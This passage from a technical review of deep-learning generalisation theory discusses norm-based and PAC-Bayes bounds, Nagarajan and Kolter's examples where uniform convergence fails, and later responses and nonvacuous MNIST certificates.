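|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | at least n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Same, with 32 examples per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.066) at best | n^(−0.35) |

With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fall as the training set grows, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. At a fixed 16,384 training examples, moving from large batches to small ones raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights that does little harm to the classifier. The bounds therefore do not always grow with the training set, but a bound that can rise while test error falls under ordinary training settings cannot be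 a general explanation. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence itself can fail in some learning problems.

### The path norm

Multiplying whole-layer norms ignores whether large weights in one layer feed into large weights in the next. The *path norm* accounts for this by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then summing these products over all routes. Scaling up one ReLU layer and scaling down the next by the same factor changes neither the path norm nor the network's function.

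Dziugaite and Roy evaluated a Rademacher bound based on the path norm, φ, for a network with one hidden layer of 600 ReLU units, trained on a two-class version of MNIST. For a network with L layers, trained on n examples with D input coordinates, the Rademacher complexity is at most 2^L·φ·√(ln(2D)/n) times the largest input coordinate. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and 55,000 examples, the complexity term in the error bound is below 1 only if φ is less than about 11 times the margin. The bound is better than random guessing between two classes only if φ is less than about 5 times the margin.

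With ordinary initial weights, the bound was vacuous before training began, so Dziugaite and Roy reduced the weights' standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.0001 to get nonvacuous values to plot. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data, before the training error had fallen appreciably below chance, because the path norm grew faster than the margins. They also chose the margin scale after seeing the data without correcting the bound for that choice, which made the bound look tighter than it should.

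Penalising the path norm during training gave informative bounds only when the penalty was excessive. The penalty lowered the path norm but made the classifier much worse, with training error levelling off at about 20 and 30 per cent at the two reported strengths.

### Which measures track generalisation?

Each of these experiments varied only a few settings. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and trained every network until its loss reached the same threshold. They then computed 40 measures, some taken from bounds and others from empirical observations.

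Their basic score was Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, it records whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. A τ of 1 means all pairs agree, −1 means all disagree, and 0 means there is no relation. But a measure that tracked depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would still get a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged it over all seven settings. This reduces the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

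Many norm-based measures predicted the generalisation gap poorly. The measure based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, meaning networks with higher values tended to generalise better. Sharpness measures, which include PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. They measure how much random or adversarial changes to the weights raise the training loss. Some measures of optimisation speed and gradient noise were also predictive.

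Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because it can hide the failure of a theory that predicts the effect of width correctly but the effect of depth backwards. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks and scored each measure by its worst setting. Every measure predicted the direction of change wrongly 100 per cent of the time under at least one intervention.

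That criterion is severe because a single bad setting is enough to fail a measure, so the results for separate settings are more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, which suggests that the growth found by Nagarajan and Kolter occurs only with particular ways of training. All had trouble with width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large share of cases. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. *Position* (2025) finds that many measures are also fragile under small changes to training. Norm-based measures, for example, can shift drastically even when test error hardly changes.

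### Bounds measured from the random start

The numerical values have improved for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with distance from the random start. For a network with one output, their measure is

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, wⱼ⁰ their starting values, and vⱼ the unit's output weight. A unit that training barely moves adds almost nothing, however large its starting weights. The gap is at most of order κ/√n for inputs of length 1, plus a term for the random features present at the start. The width enters κ's coefficient only through a logarithm, whereas the two spectral bounds can grow with √H.

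Lei and Xie trained ReLU networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million weights. With all constants included, their bound was the only one they computed that stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks.

A bound below 1 can still be worse than guessing, which gives an error of 0.5 on two classes. The bound also limits only the generalisation gap, so the training loss, which here penalises margins below 1, has to be added to it. The tasks are easy, and the networks have a single hidden layer, so no product of norms builds up with depth. Lei and Xie's experiments vary the width but not the amount of data, so they don't test whether the bound falls with the sample size n as fast as the test error does.

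## Two learning problems where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which uniform convergence gives a bound close to 1, even if the class contains only predictors that training returns on typical samples, all with a true error near zero. Norm-based bounds cover every network whose weights meet some condition, and in these problems no stricter condition would tighten them enough to be informative.

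### A linear classifier that memorises noise

In the linear example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of a signal part s and a noise part z. The signal has a few coordinates and depends only on the label. It is given by s = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise is independent of the label and has D coordinates, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

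The classifier predicts the sign of the score h(x) = v·s + w·z. Its weights v and w start at zero, and training takes one gradient step for each example to increase y·h(x), with a learning rate of 1. Each step adds y·s = 2u to the signal weights and y·z to the noise weights. After n examples,

v = 2n·u  and  w = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₙzₙ

A prediction is correct when y·h(x) is positive. The signal contributes 4n·|u|² = 4 to this quantity for every input. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

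- For a training example, w contains that example's own noise vector, which contributes |z|², or about 32. The total is 36.
- For the same example with its noise reversed from z to −z, the noise contributes −32 and the total is −28.
- For a new input, the noise is unrelated to w. It contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), so the total is close to 4 if D is far larger than n.

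The noise vectors of the other training examples add a random amount of the same size to the first two totals. With 1,000 training examples, the error rates are as follows:

| Noise coordinates D | Standard deviation of the random part | Error on new inputs (%) | Error on noise-reversed training inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 35 | 99.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 11 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 100 |
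| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 100 |

The classifier generalises well when D is large, although most of its weight vector is memorised noise. The signal weights have length 2√n and the noise weights about 5.7√n, so the full weight vector has length 6√n. This growth cancels the √n in the denominator of the Rademacher bound for linear predictors. With inputs of length 5.7 and a margin of 36, the complexity term is about 1.9 for every n.

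In this example, the error on new inputs rises with n for a fixed D, which is unrealistic. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of making the signal so easy to learn. If training had to estimate the boundary between the classes from K signal coordinates, that would add an error of order √(K/n), which falls as n grows and dominates when D is large enough.

### The smallest class that covers training

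To rule out every choice of class, they define the *tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound*:

1. Choose a set T of possible training samples with total probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Form the class of predictors that training returns on the samples in T.
3. Find the largest value of |R(h) − R̂(h)| over every predictor h in this class and every sample in T, with R̂(h) measured on that sample.

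The bound is the smallest value that any choice of T can give. A smaller class would omit predictors that training returns on samples in T. Choosing the best T also requires knowing the full data distribution, which nobody does in practice.

Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4. If D is at least a constant times both n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε), the generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

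The proof pairs each training sample S with a sample S′ that is identical except that every noise vector is reversed. Let h be the classifier trained on S. Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so S′ is as likely as S. The true error of h is at most ε, but its empirical risk on S′ is 1. If T contains both samples, step 3 includes the pair h and S′, for which true error and empirical risk differ by at least 1 − ε.

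T may leave out samples with total probability at most δ, which is not enough to exclude the bad ones. Samples come in pairs, and each member of a pair is bad for the classifier trained on the other. T would have to omit at least one sample from almost every pair, which is about half of the total probability, and δ is at most a quarter. Each predictor has only a small set of bad samples, but a uniform convergence bound must use the same T for all predictors.

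Making the bound depend on the trained weights, as the spectral bounds do, does not avoid the problem. If the bound for h must hold for |R(h) − R̂(h)| on every sample in T, it must be at least as large as the gap on S′. Nagarajan and Kolter show that such a bound is at least 1 − ε for most training samples.

### Two concentric spheres

In Nagarajan and Kolter's second problem, the inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label indicates which sphere an input is on. The inputs have no separate noise coordinates. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, using ordinary SGD and the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments.

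The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. The researchers then moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even with about 60,000 of them. Because points are uniformly distributed on each sphere, the moved sample is as likely as the original, and the argument from the linear example applies. Uniform convergence was proved to fail in the linear example, but the evidence for its failure here comes from measured errors.

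The argument against uniform convergence needs a whole misclassified sample that corresponds to the training points and follows the data distribution. Ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, would not be enough. As Nagarajan explains, earlier work on the same spheres found errors by moving test points in arbitrary directions.

In plots, the decision boundary bulged around each training point, so that the nearest point on the other sphere got the same label. Around random test points, it mostly ran between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds networks that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities that depend on the training data. The large-scale simplicity would explain the low test error, and the irregularities would cause uniform convergence to fail.

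The effect depends on the experiment's settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved training points perfectly. The effect also weakened when the training set was too large relative to the network and the input dimension.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to the output bias, a constant that the last layer adds to the score. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only bias is in the output layer. When an input x is stretched by a factor α, the score of such a network becomes

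f(αx) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·c

where c depends on the size of the output bias and on the training data. If c is zero, stretching an input never changes the sign of its score, so every moved training point keeps its old label and is wrong. Suppose the network scores inner training points +1 and outer ones −1. An inner point moved outwards then has a score of 1.1 − 0.1c, which is correct only if c exceeds 11. An outer point moved inwards is correct only if c exceeds 10. With an outer radius of 2 these thresholds fall to 2 and 1, which fits the finding that the effect disappears there.

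Bachmann and colleagues found that the effect disappears if the output bias is larger or the training set exceeds a critical size. When the bias was too small, the effect persisted even when they tried to separate the network into a clean part and a noisy part using the most natural mathematical decomposition. They conclude that the failure comes from this data set and from an architecture that favours an input's direction over its length, not from a deeper problem with neural networks. Their results don't affect Theorem 3.1, but they make the spheres weak evidence for the conjecture about deep networks in general.

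### The claim about PAC-Bayes bounds

Theorem 3.1 applies directly to bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which limit the gap between true and empirical risk in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only how far the true risk exceeds the empirical risk. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail too, because they derive from a limit on the divergence between the two risks, which is small only when the risks are close, regardless of which is larger.

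Their argument concerns bounds for a single network that are derived from a bound for a stochastic predictor. One kind adds to that bound the differences in error between the network and its randomised version, on the sample and on the distribution. In the linear example, its worst case over typical samples and predictors is at least about 0.22. Another kind, which includes the spectral bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, requires margins large enough that the noise in the weights doesn't matter, and its worst case is at least about 1.

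Only the second result shows that a bound is vacuous. With two equally common classes, a guaranteed error of 0.22 would be much better than guessing, although the bound could never get close to the true error, which is nearly zero. Neither result rules out a small bound for the stochastic predictor itself.

### Bounding a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate g that resembles the trained predictor h. They split the average generalisation gap of h into three parts:

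R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(h)]

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket. In the linear example, g could be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This g makes no errors on training or new inputs, so the last bracket is zero, and it has few weights, so the middle bracket is easy to bound. The first bracket is at most ε, but showing this requires the calculation for new inputs, which uses the distribution of the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that g has a good bound and that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the trained classifier. The surrogate argument extends it by using the noise calculation to bound the first bracket.

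Negrea and colleagues work through a similar example with strings of 2d random bits, labelled by whether more than d of the bits are 1. Their learner errs only on bit-flipped copies of its n training strings, so its true error is at most n·2^(−2d), but it gets every string in the flipped sample wrong. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training string with random bits, redrawn for each new input. This leaves the average true error unchanged, barely raises the training error, and cuts the error on the flipped sample to about 2^(−k). With 1,000 strings of 100 bits, redrawing 20 bits of each gives a bound of 0.014 on the average gap.

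The method explains nothing if g discards too much information about the training data. If g does not depend on the training data at all, its class has one member and uniform convergence holds trivially, but the other brackets then contain everything that needed explaining. The method is informative only when someone can bound those brackets separately.

### Only predictors with zero training error

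In the linear example, the classifier that breaks the bound has a high error on the sample used for the comparison. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call this "not a particularly concerning failure mode", because users worry about predictors that look better than they are. If training always reaches zero error, a bound only needs to cover predictors with zero training error. Textbooks have long used this restricted form of uniform convergence for problems without label noise.

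Ordinary two-sided uniform convergence also fails for linear regression with noisy labels, a few useful features and a huge number of irrelevant ones. Many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the shortest one has a true risk that approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible. In the simplest case, with no useful features, a predictor trained on the sample with the signs of its irrelevant features flipped predicts −y for each original example with label y. Its squared error on the original sample averages 4σ², while its true risk is σ², so any uniform bound on the gap between the two must be at least 3σ².

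Restricting the class to exact fits removes such predictors. Zhou and colleagues prove that among exact fits whose weight vectors are at most α times as long as the shortest, the worst true risk approaches α²σ². A solution 10 per cent longer than the shortest therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. A short weight vector and an exact fit together guarantee good predictions in this problem, though neither is enough alone.

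Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to finite samples and to Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every exact fit of length at most B satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·E[|x|²]/n

where γ shrinks as n grows, provided that B is at least the length of the true weight vector. The leading constant of 1 is essential, because for the shortest exact fit the rest of the expression approaches σ² in the favourable cases. A constant of 2 would leave a guarantee twice the achievable risk, and the best earlier result of this kind had a factor of up to 200,000·log³n. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs and squared loss, so it gives no bound for a trained neural network.

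### One-sided bounds and the surviving claim

None of these replies overturns Theorem 3.1, and two of them prove similar failures in other problems. Two-sided uniform convergence over a fixed class cannot explain why these predictors generalise, however closely the class is tailored to the training method. But uniform convergence does work for linear regression when it is restricted to predictors that fit the training data exactly, so the broader suggestion that it is the wrong tool does not follow.

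Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, which limit only R(h) − R̂(h). Zhou and colleagues explain why the theorem cannot be extended to such bounds for a single known distribution. If training nearly always returns predictors with low true risk, the class of those predictors automatically has a small one-sided gap. But proving a bound this way assumes the good performance it was supposed to explain.

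In practice a bound has to work without knowledge of the distribution. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues prove in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) that one-sided uniform convergence also fails if the same class must serve a whole family of distributions, such as all possible directions of the signal. The linear example shows how this can happen. If we reverse the signal in a training sample instead of the noise, the result is a typical sample from another distribution in the family. A classifier trained on it scores −4 + 32 = 28 on the original sample, so it makes no errors there, but it scores about −4 on new inputs from the original distribution and gets nearly all of them wrong. This result strengthens that part of the original claim, but only for bounds that must hold for more than one distribution.

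The misleading classifier has zero training error and the same weight norm as the good one, so the restriction that works for regression does not help here. The margin distinguishes them, but only near its maximum. For weight vectors of equal length and very large D, the good classifier has the largest possible margin, and the misleading one has 78 per cent of it. A classifier that uses only the noise weights has 94 per cent of the largest margin and still has a true error of one half. Glasgow and colleagues prove, without using uniform convergence, that when the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum generalises. Their proofs cover linear classifiers and a two-layer network on a non-linear problem. Classical margin bounds do not capture this effect because they improve only gradually as the margin grows.

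Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Weight decay is unlikely to help in the linear example. Glasgow and colleagues note that minimising the logistic loss with weak weight decay leads to the maximum-margin solution, which in this example contains all the memorised noise.

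## A PAC-Bayes bound for MNIST networks that is not vacuous

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes theory to compute error bounds of 16 to 22 per cent for MNIST networks whose VC-dimension bounds are vacuous. To their knowledge, these were the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They chose the posterior by minimising the bound.

### The cost of precise weights

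A posterior concentrated on the trained weights has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior. Adding noise to the weights makes the divergence finite, but it can still be huge because it adds up over the weights. If the prior gives weight i a mean wᵢ⁰ and variance λ, and the posterior gives it a mean wᵢ and variance sᵢ, then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ sᵢ/λ − 1 + ln(λ/sᵢ) + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²/λ ]

The last term is the cost of moving the weight. The other terms are the cost of specifying it more precisely than the prior does. Even if training moved no weight at all, precision alone could make the bound vacuous. For 471,000 weights and 55,000 examples, the square-root form gives:

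| Posterior noise relative to prior noise (standard deviations) | KL per weight | Total KL | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 1,930,000 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 851,000 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 150,000 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 4,900 | 0.21 |

The bound is therefore informative only if most weights stay almost as noisy as they were under the prior. With that much noise, the predictor can have a low training error only if the trained network lies in a flat region, where large random changes to most weights hardly affect its predictions. Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) had similarly argued that weights in a flat region have a short description, because they can be written down with few digits.

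Langford and Caruana had already computed PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind in 2001, for networks with two hidden units. They changed each weight separately to find how much noise it tolerated. This method does not work for large networks, where changing a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used gradient descent to find the noise levels for all the weights together.

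### Building the prior and the posterior

They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The procedure had six steps:

1. Train a fully connected ReLU network with SGD for 20 passes over the data.
2. Centre the prior on the network's random starting weights, with the same variance λ for every weight. The bound permits this because the starting weights do not depend on the data.
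3. Give the posterior a separate mean and variance for every weight. The means start at the trained weights, and the variances start at the weights' absolute values.
4. Minimise the sum of the training loss and the square-root term over the means, the variances and λ, in 200,000 gradient steps. Each step draws fresh noise and evaluates the network with the perturbed weights. The error rate has no useful gradient, so the training loss is a logistic loss, scaled so that it is never below the error.
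5. Correct for having chosen λ with the data. Only the values 0.1·exp(−j/100) are allowed, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and value j gets a share 6/(π²j²) of the confidence parameter δ. The shares add up to 1, so by the union bound the guarantee holds for every allowed λ at once. Near the initial λ of exp(−6), j is about 370, and the correction is equivalent to adding about 12 to the KL divergence.
6. Estimate the stochastic predictor's training error. Nobody can compute its average over the posterior exactly, so the researchers drew 150,000 networks and used an upper confidence limit on their mean error. This raised the figure by only 0.001 to 0.002.

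The PAC-Bayes bound may fail with probability 0.025 and the estimate in step 6 with probability 0.01, so the final guarantee holds with probability 0.965.

### From a KL divergence of 5,144 to a bound of 0.161

Although the optimisation used the square-root form, the reported bound comes from a tighter one. For two error rates q and p, define

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

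kl( E_Q[R̂(h)] ‖ E_Q[R(h)] ) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The bound on the true error is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most K, where q is the training error. This p has no simple formula, but a few steps of Newton's method find it. The square-root form follows from the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which is loose when q is close to zero. When the training error is zero and K is small, the kl form gives a bound of about K, whereas the square-root form gives the much larger √(K/2).

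For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the KL divergence was 5,144. The confidence term and the correction for λ add about 27, so K = 5,171/54,999 = 0.094. The stochastic predictor's training error was 0.028. The bound on the true error is 0.161, the value at which the kl between the training error and the true error reaches K. The square-root form would have given a looser bound of 0.028 + √(0.094/2) = 0.245.

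| 600-unit network | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, training error | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Original network, test error | 0.018 | 0.508 |
| Stochastic predictor, training error | 0.028 | 0.112 |
| Stochastic predictor, test error | 0.034 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Reported PAC-Bayes bound | 0.161 | 1.352 |

With true labels, the bound is nearly five times the stochastic predictor's test error and nine times that of the original network. It is a much looser guarantee than a bound from held-out images, which would be about 3 per cent. But it uses only the training set and the random initial weights, so it could explain why the network generalises.

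The bound also grew slowly with network size. Increasing the network from 326,000 to 2.4 million weights raised the KL divergence from 5,791 to 8,558 and the bound from 0.170 to 0.223.

The evidence that SGD finds flat regions is less direct, because optimising the bound also moved the centre of the posterior. Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 networks from the final posterior and found that the network SGD had found was closer to the centre than any of them, when distances were scaled by the noise in each weight. This test is easy to pass, because in so many dimensions almost all draws lie at about the same large distance from the centre. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether ordinary SGD tends to find flat regions.

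For random labels, the reported value of 1.352 is only the square-root term and omits the training error. The kl form of the bound cannot exceed 1 and would give about 0.99 here, while random guessing has an error rate of 0.5.

The random-label run also shows that the method is inefficient. The true error on coin-flip labels is always 0.5, so the kl form of the bound implies that a stochastic predictor with a training error of 0.112 on 55,000 such labels must nearly always have a KL divergence of at least about 18,800. The optimised posterior's KL divergence was more than ten times that minimum, so most of it did not come from memorising labels.

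### Posteriors with dependent weights

The KL divergence would have to fall from 5,144 to about 300 to certify an error of 5 per cent for the 600-unit network at the same training error. One obstacle is that the posterior treats the weights as independent. If two weights can change safely only in a coordinated way, independent noise has to be small in both.

A posterior with arbitrary correlations is impractical because it would need about 110 billion numbers for the first layer of this network. Huang, Touati and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, multiply a layer's matrix of independent noise by one matrix on the left and another on the right. This correlates the rows and columns of weights and would need about 490,000 numbers for the same layer. They also use nonlinear versions of this transformation, for which the KL divergence has no formula and has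 to be estimated by sampling, with a further correction to the bound. They report that modelling these dependencies reduces the bound on the gap.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, replace the Gaussian with the *Gibbs posterior*, which multiplies the prior probability of each predictor by exp(−β·R̂(h)) and then normalises. A higher β favours low training error more strongly. If r(γ) is the average training error when the parameter is γ, the KL divergence is

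KL(Q‖P) = ∫₀^β ( r(γ) − r(β) ) dγ

This is the area between the training error curve and its final level. The area is small if the error falls quickly while γ is still low, which happens when the prior gives good predictors reasonable probability. With random labels the error falls more slowly, so the bound can be large even if the final training error is near zero.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the method's bounds were close to the test error for true labels and stayed above the test error for random labels. However, nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a large network, so Maurer and colleagues approximate it with noisy gradient descent. They then apply a heuristic calibration, which uses the fact that the true error on random two-class labels is one half. The computed values therefore predict the error well but are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on it.

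### Different weights that compute the same function

A network's predictions depend on the function it computes, but the KL divergence in this bound compares distributions over weights. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, for example, changes the weights but not the function. If the prior treats all orderings alike, as a Gaussian centred on zero does, spreading the posterior evenly over them would leave the predictions unchanged and could lower the KL divergence.

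Dziugaite and Roy show that the saving is at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries. With 600 hidden units, this limit is ln(600!), or about 3,240. A saving that large would be substantial, but they found no tractable way to compute the actual saving. They instead centred the prior on the random initial weights, which already fix an ordering of the units. This gave much better bounds than centring it on zero.

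The rescaling that leaves the path norm unchanged is another symmetry of ReLU networks, and it can be applied to each hidden unit separately. It can change the KL divergence without changing the predictor. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that has a single hidden unit. Both weights have posterior mean 1 and variance 1, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, so the KL divergence is 1. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 raises the divergence to 99.

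A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so a user can choose the rescaling that gives the lowest KL divergence. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that for a Gaussian prior centred on zero there is a single best rescaling, and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. On MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, the best rescaling typically cut the KL divergence by three quarters and the bound by half.

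Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1, the threshold Rouchouse and colleagues use for nonvacuous, although random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9. The experiments used priors centred on zero and the same amount of noise in every weight, so they do not show how much rescaling would tighten a bound that uses a prior centred on the random initial weights and learned variances.

Describing the network by the products of weights along its paths would, in principle, remove the rescaling symmetry completely. The KL divergence between distributions over these products is never larger than the one between distributions over weights, but it is intractable because a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and the products are not independent when paths share weights.

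### Optimising a closer approximation to the bound

In step 4, the optimisation minimised a looser formula than the one used for the final bound, and a logistic loss in place of the error rate. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, address both problems. They derive two new explicit formulas, one of which is the third row below. The values use the training error q = 0.028 and K = 0.094 from the 600-unit network:

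| Formula | Bound |
|---|---|
| q + √(K/2) | 0.245 |
| ( √(q + K/2) + √(K/2) )² | 0.241 |
| q + K + √(2qK) | 0.195 |
| Exact inversion of kl | 0.161 |

They also show how to differentiate the exact inversion, which has no closed form. Its gradient gives the correct trade-off between training error and KL divergence. A looser formula gives the wrong trade-off, so the optimiser may accept too much training error to reduce the KL divergence, or the reverse. To target the error rate instead of the cross-entropy loss, they estimate the ratio between the two during training. This ratio stayed roughly constant.

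On MNIST with all ten classes, optimising the second formula gave a bound of 0.425 on the error rate, and optimising the third gave 0.335. Optimising the exact inversion with the correction for the error rate reduced the bound to 0.325. But also tuning the weight of the KL term brought all three methods to 0.315. The better formulas therefore mainly reduce the need for tuning, and the remaining looseness comes from the KL divergence.

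The certified predictors were also poor classifiers. The one trained with the third formula had a test error of 16 per cent, and the network at the centre of its posterior had an error of 10 per cent. The ordinary MNIST networks of Rouchouse and colleagues averaged 2.5 per cent.

For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with about 10,000 to 316,000 weights, optimising the exact inversion gave bounds of 0.74 to 0.76, which are better than guessing but far from useful. With larger networks, the optimisation reduced the KL divergence to zero, so the posterior stayed at the prior and nothing was learned. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that the KL term penalises the number of weights too heavily, and they doubt that current PAC-Bayes theory can explain why deep learning works. The slow growth on two-class MNIST shows that the KL term is not always proportional to the number of weights,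 but their CIFAR-10 results show that the problem returns on a harder task.

### A prior over data distributions

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, tries to remove the number of weights from the bound. The prior is a *Dirichlet process*, a probability distribution over data distributions, and the training examples update it to a posterior. Randomly drawing a data distribution from the prior or the posterior and training a network on it gives a corresponding distribution over weights.

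Processing two random quantities in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions. The divergence between the two distributions over weights is therefore at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes, whatever the size of the network. To calculate a value, Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and computes the divergence from the number of training images in each cell. The reported MNIST certificates range from 16.1 per cent for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to 8.8 per cent for a convolutional network with 4.2 million.

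These certificates are not valid because the proof has a gap. Reducing the data distributions to 256 cells discards information, so the computed divergence is a lower bound on the divergence between the full processes, but the proof requires an upper bound. For the uniform base distribution used in the experiments, the full divergence is infinite because distributions drawn from the posterior always give positive probability to the exact training examples, while those drawn from the prior almost never do.

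The mistake becomes clear when the labels are random. The cells don't depend on the labels, so the cell counts, and therefore the permitted gap of about 8.7 per cent, would stay the same. A network that memorised the random labels would be certified to have an error of at most about 9 per cent, but its true error would be 90 per cent.

### Predictors that redraw their weights

All the valid bounds above apply to a stochastic predictor. The bound of 0.161 limits the error averaged over draws of weights from the posterior, so a user who draws one set of weights and keeps it may get an error above 0.161. The original network trained by SGD has no guarantee, even though it made about half as many test errors as the stochastic predictor.

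A majority vote over the posterior gives a deterministic predictor. With two classes, the vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the posterior's networks are wrong on it, so its error is at most twice that of the stochastic predictor. For the 600-unit network, this gives a bound of 0.322.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, Biggs and Guedj apply this fact to ordinary networks with one hidden layer. If a suitable smooth activation function replaces the ReLU, such a network computes exactly the majority vote of a random network whose hidden units output only −1 or +1. On ten-class MNIST, a related approximate construction gave a bound of 0.693 for a network with a test error of 0.043. On a two-class version, the exact construction gave a bound of 0.837, which is below 1 but worse than guessing, for a network with a test error of 0.038. Priors trained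 on part of the data tighten these bounds considerably. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also uses such priors to certify an error of at most 4.83 per cent for an unmodified MNIST network, compared with 2.28 per cent for the stochastic predictor on which that guarantee rests.

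## Priors trained on part of the data, compared with a held-out test

A PAC-Bayes prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on any others. A researcher can therefore train a network on part of the training set, centre the prior on its weights, and compute the bound from the rest. The resulting bounds are far tighter than those from a prior centred on random weights. But the tightest differ little from an ordinary test on held-out data, which is simpler and usually gives a tighter upper bound on the error.

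### Splitting the training set

Suppose that m of the n training examples go into the prior. The posterior may still depend on all n. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains, the kl form of the bound then becomes

kl( q ‖ E_Q[R(h)] ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Pₘ) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ) / (n − m)

where Pₘ is the trained prior and q is the stochastic predictor's average error on the n − m examples that played no part in the prior.

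Dividing by n − m instead of n loosens the bound, by a factor of two if the split is even, but the KL divergence can fall by a much larger factor. A network trained on half the images is already close to a good solution, so the weights need to move much less from the prior's centre. The prior can also have little noise around that centre, so precise weights no longer add much to the divergence.

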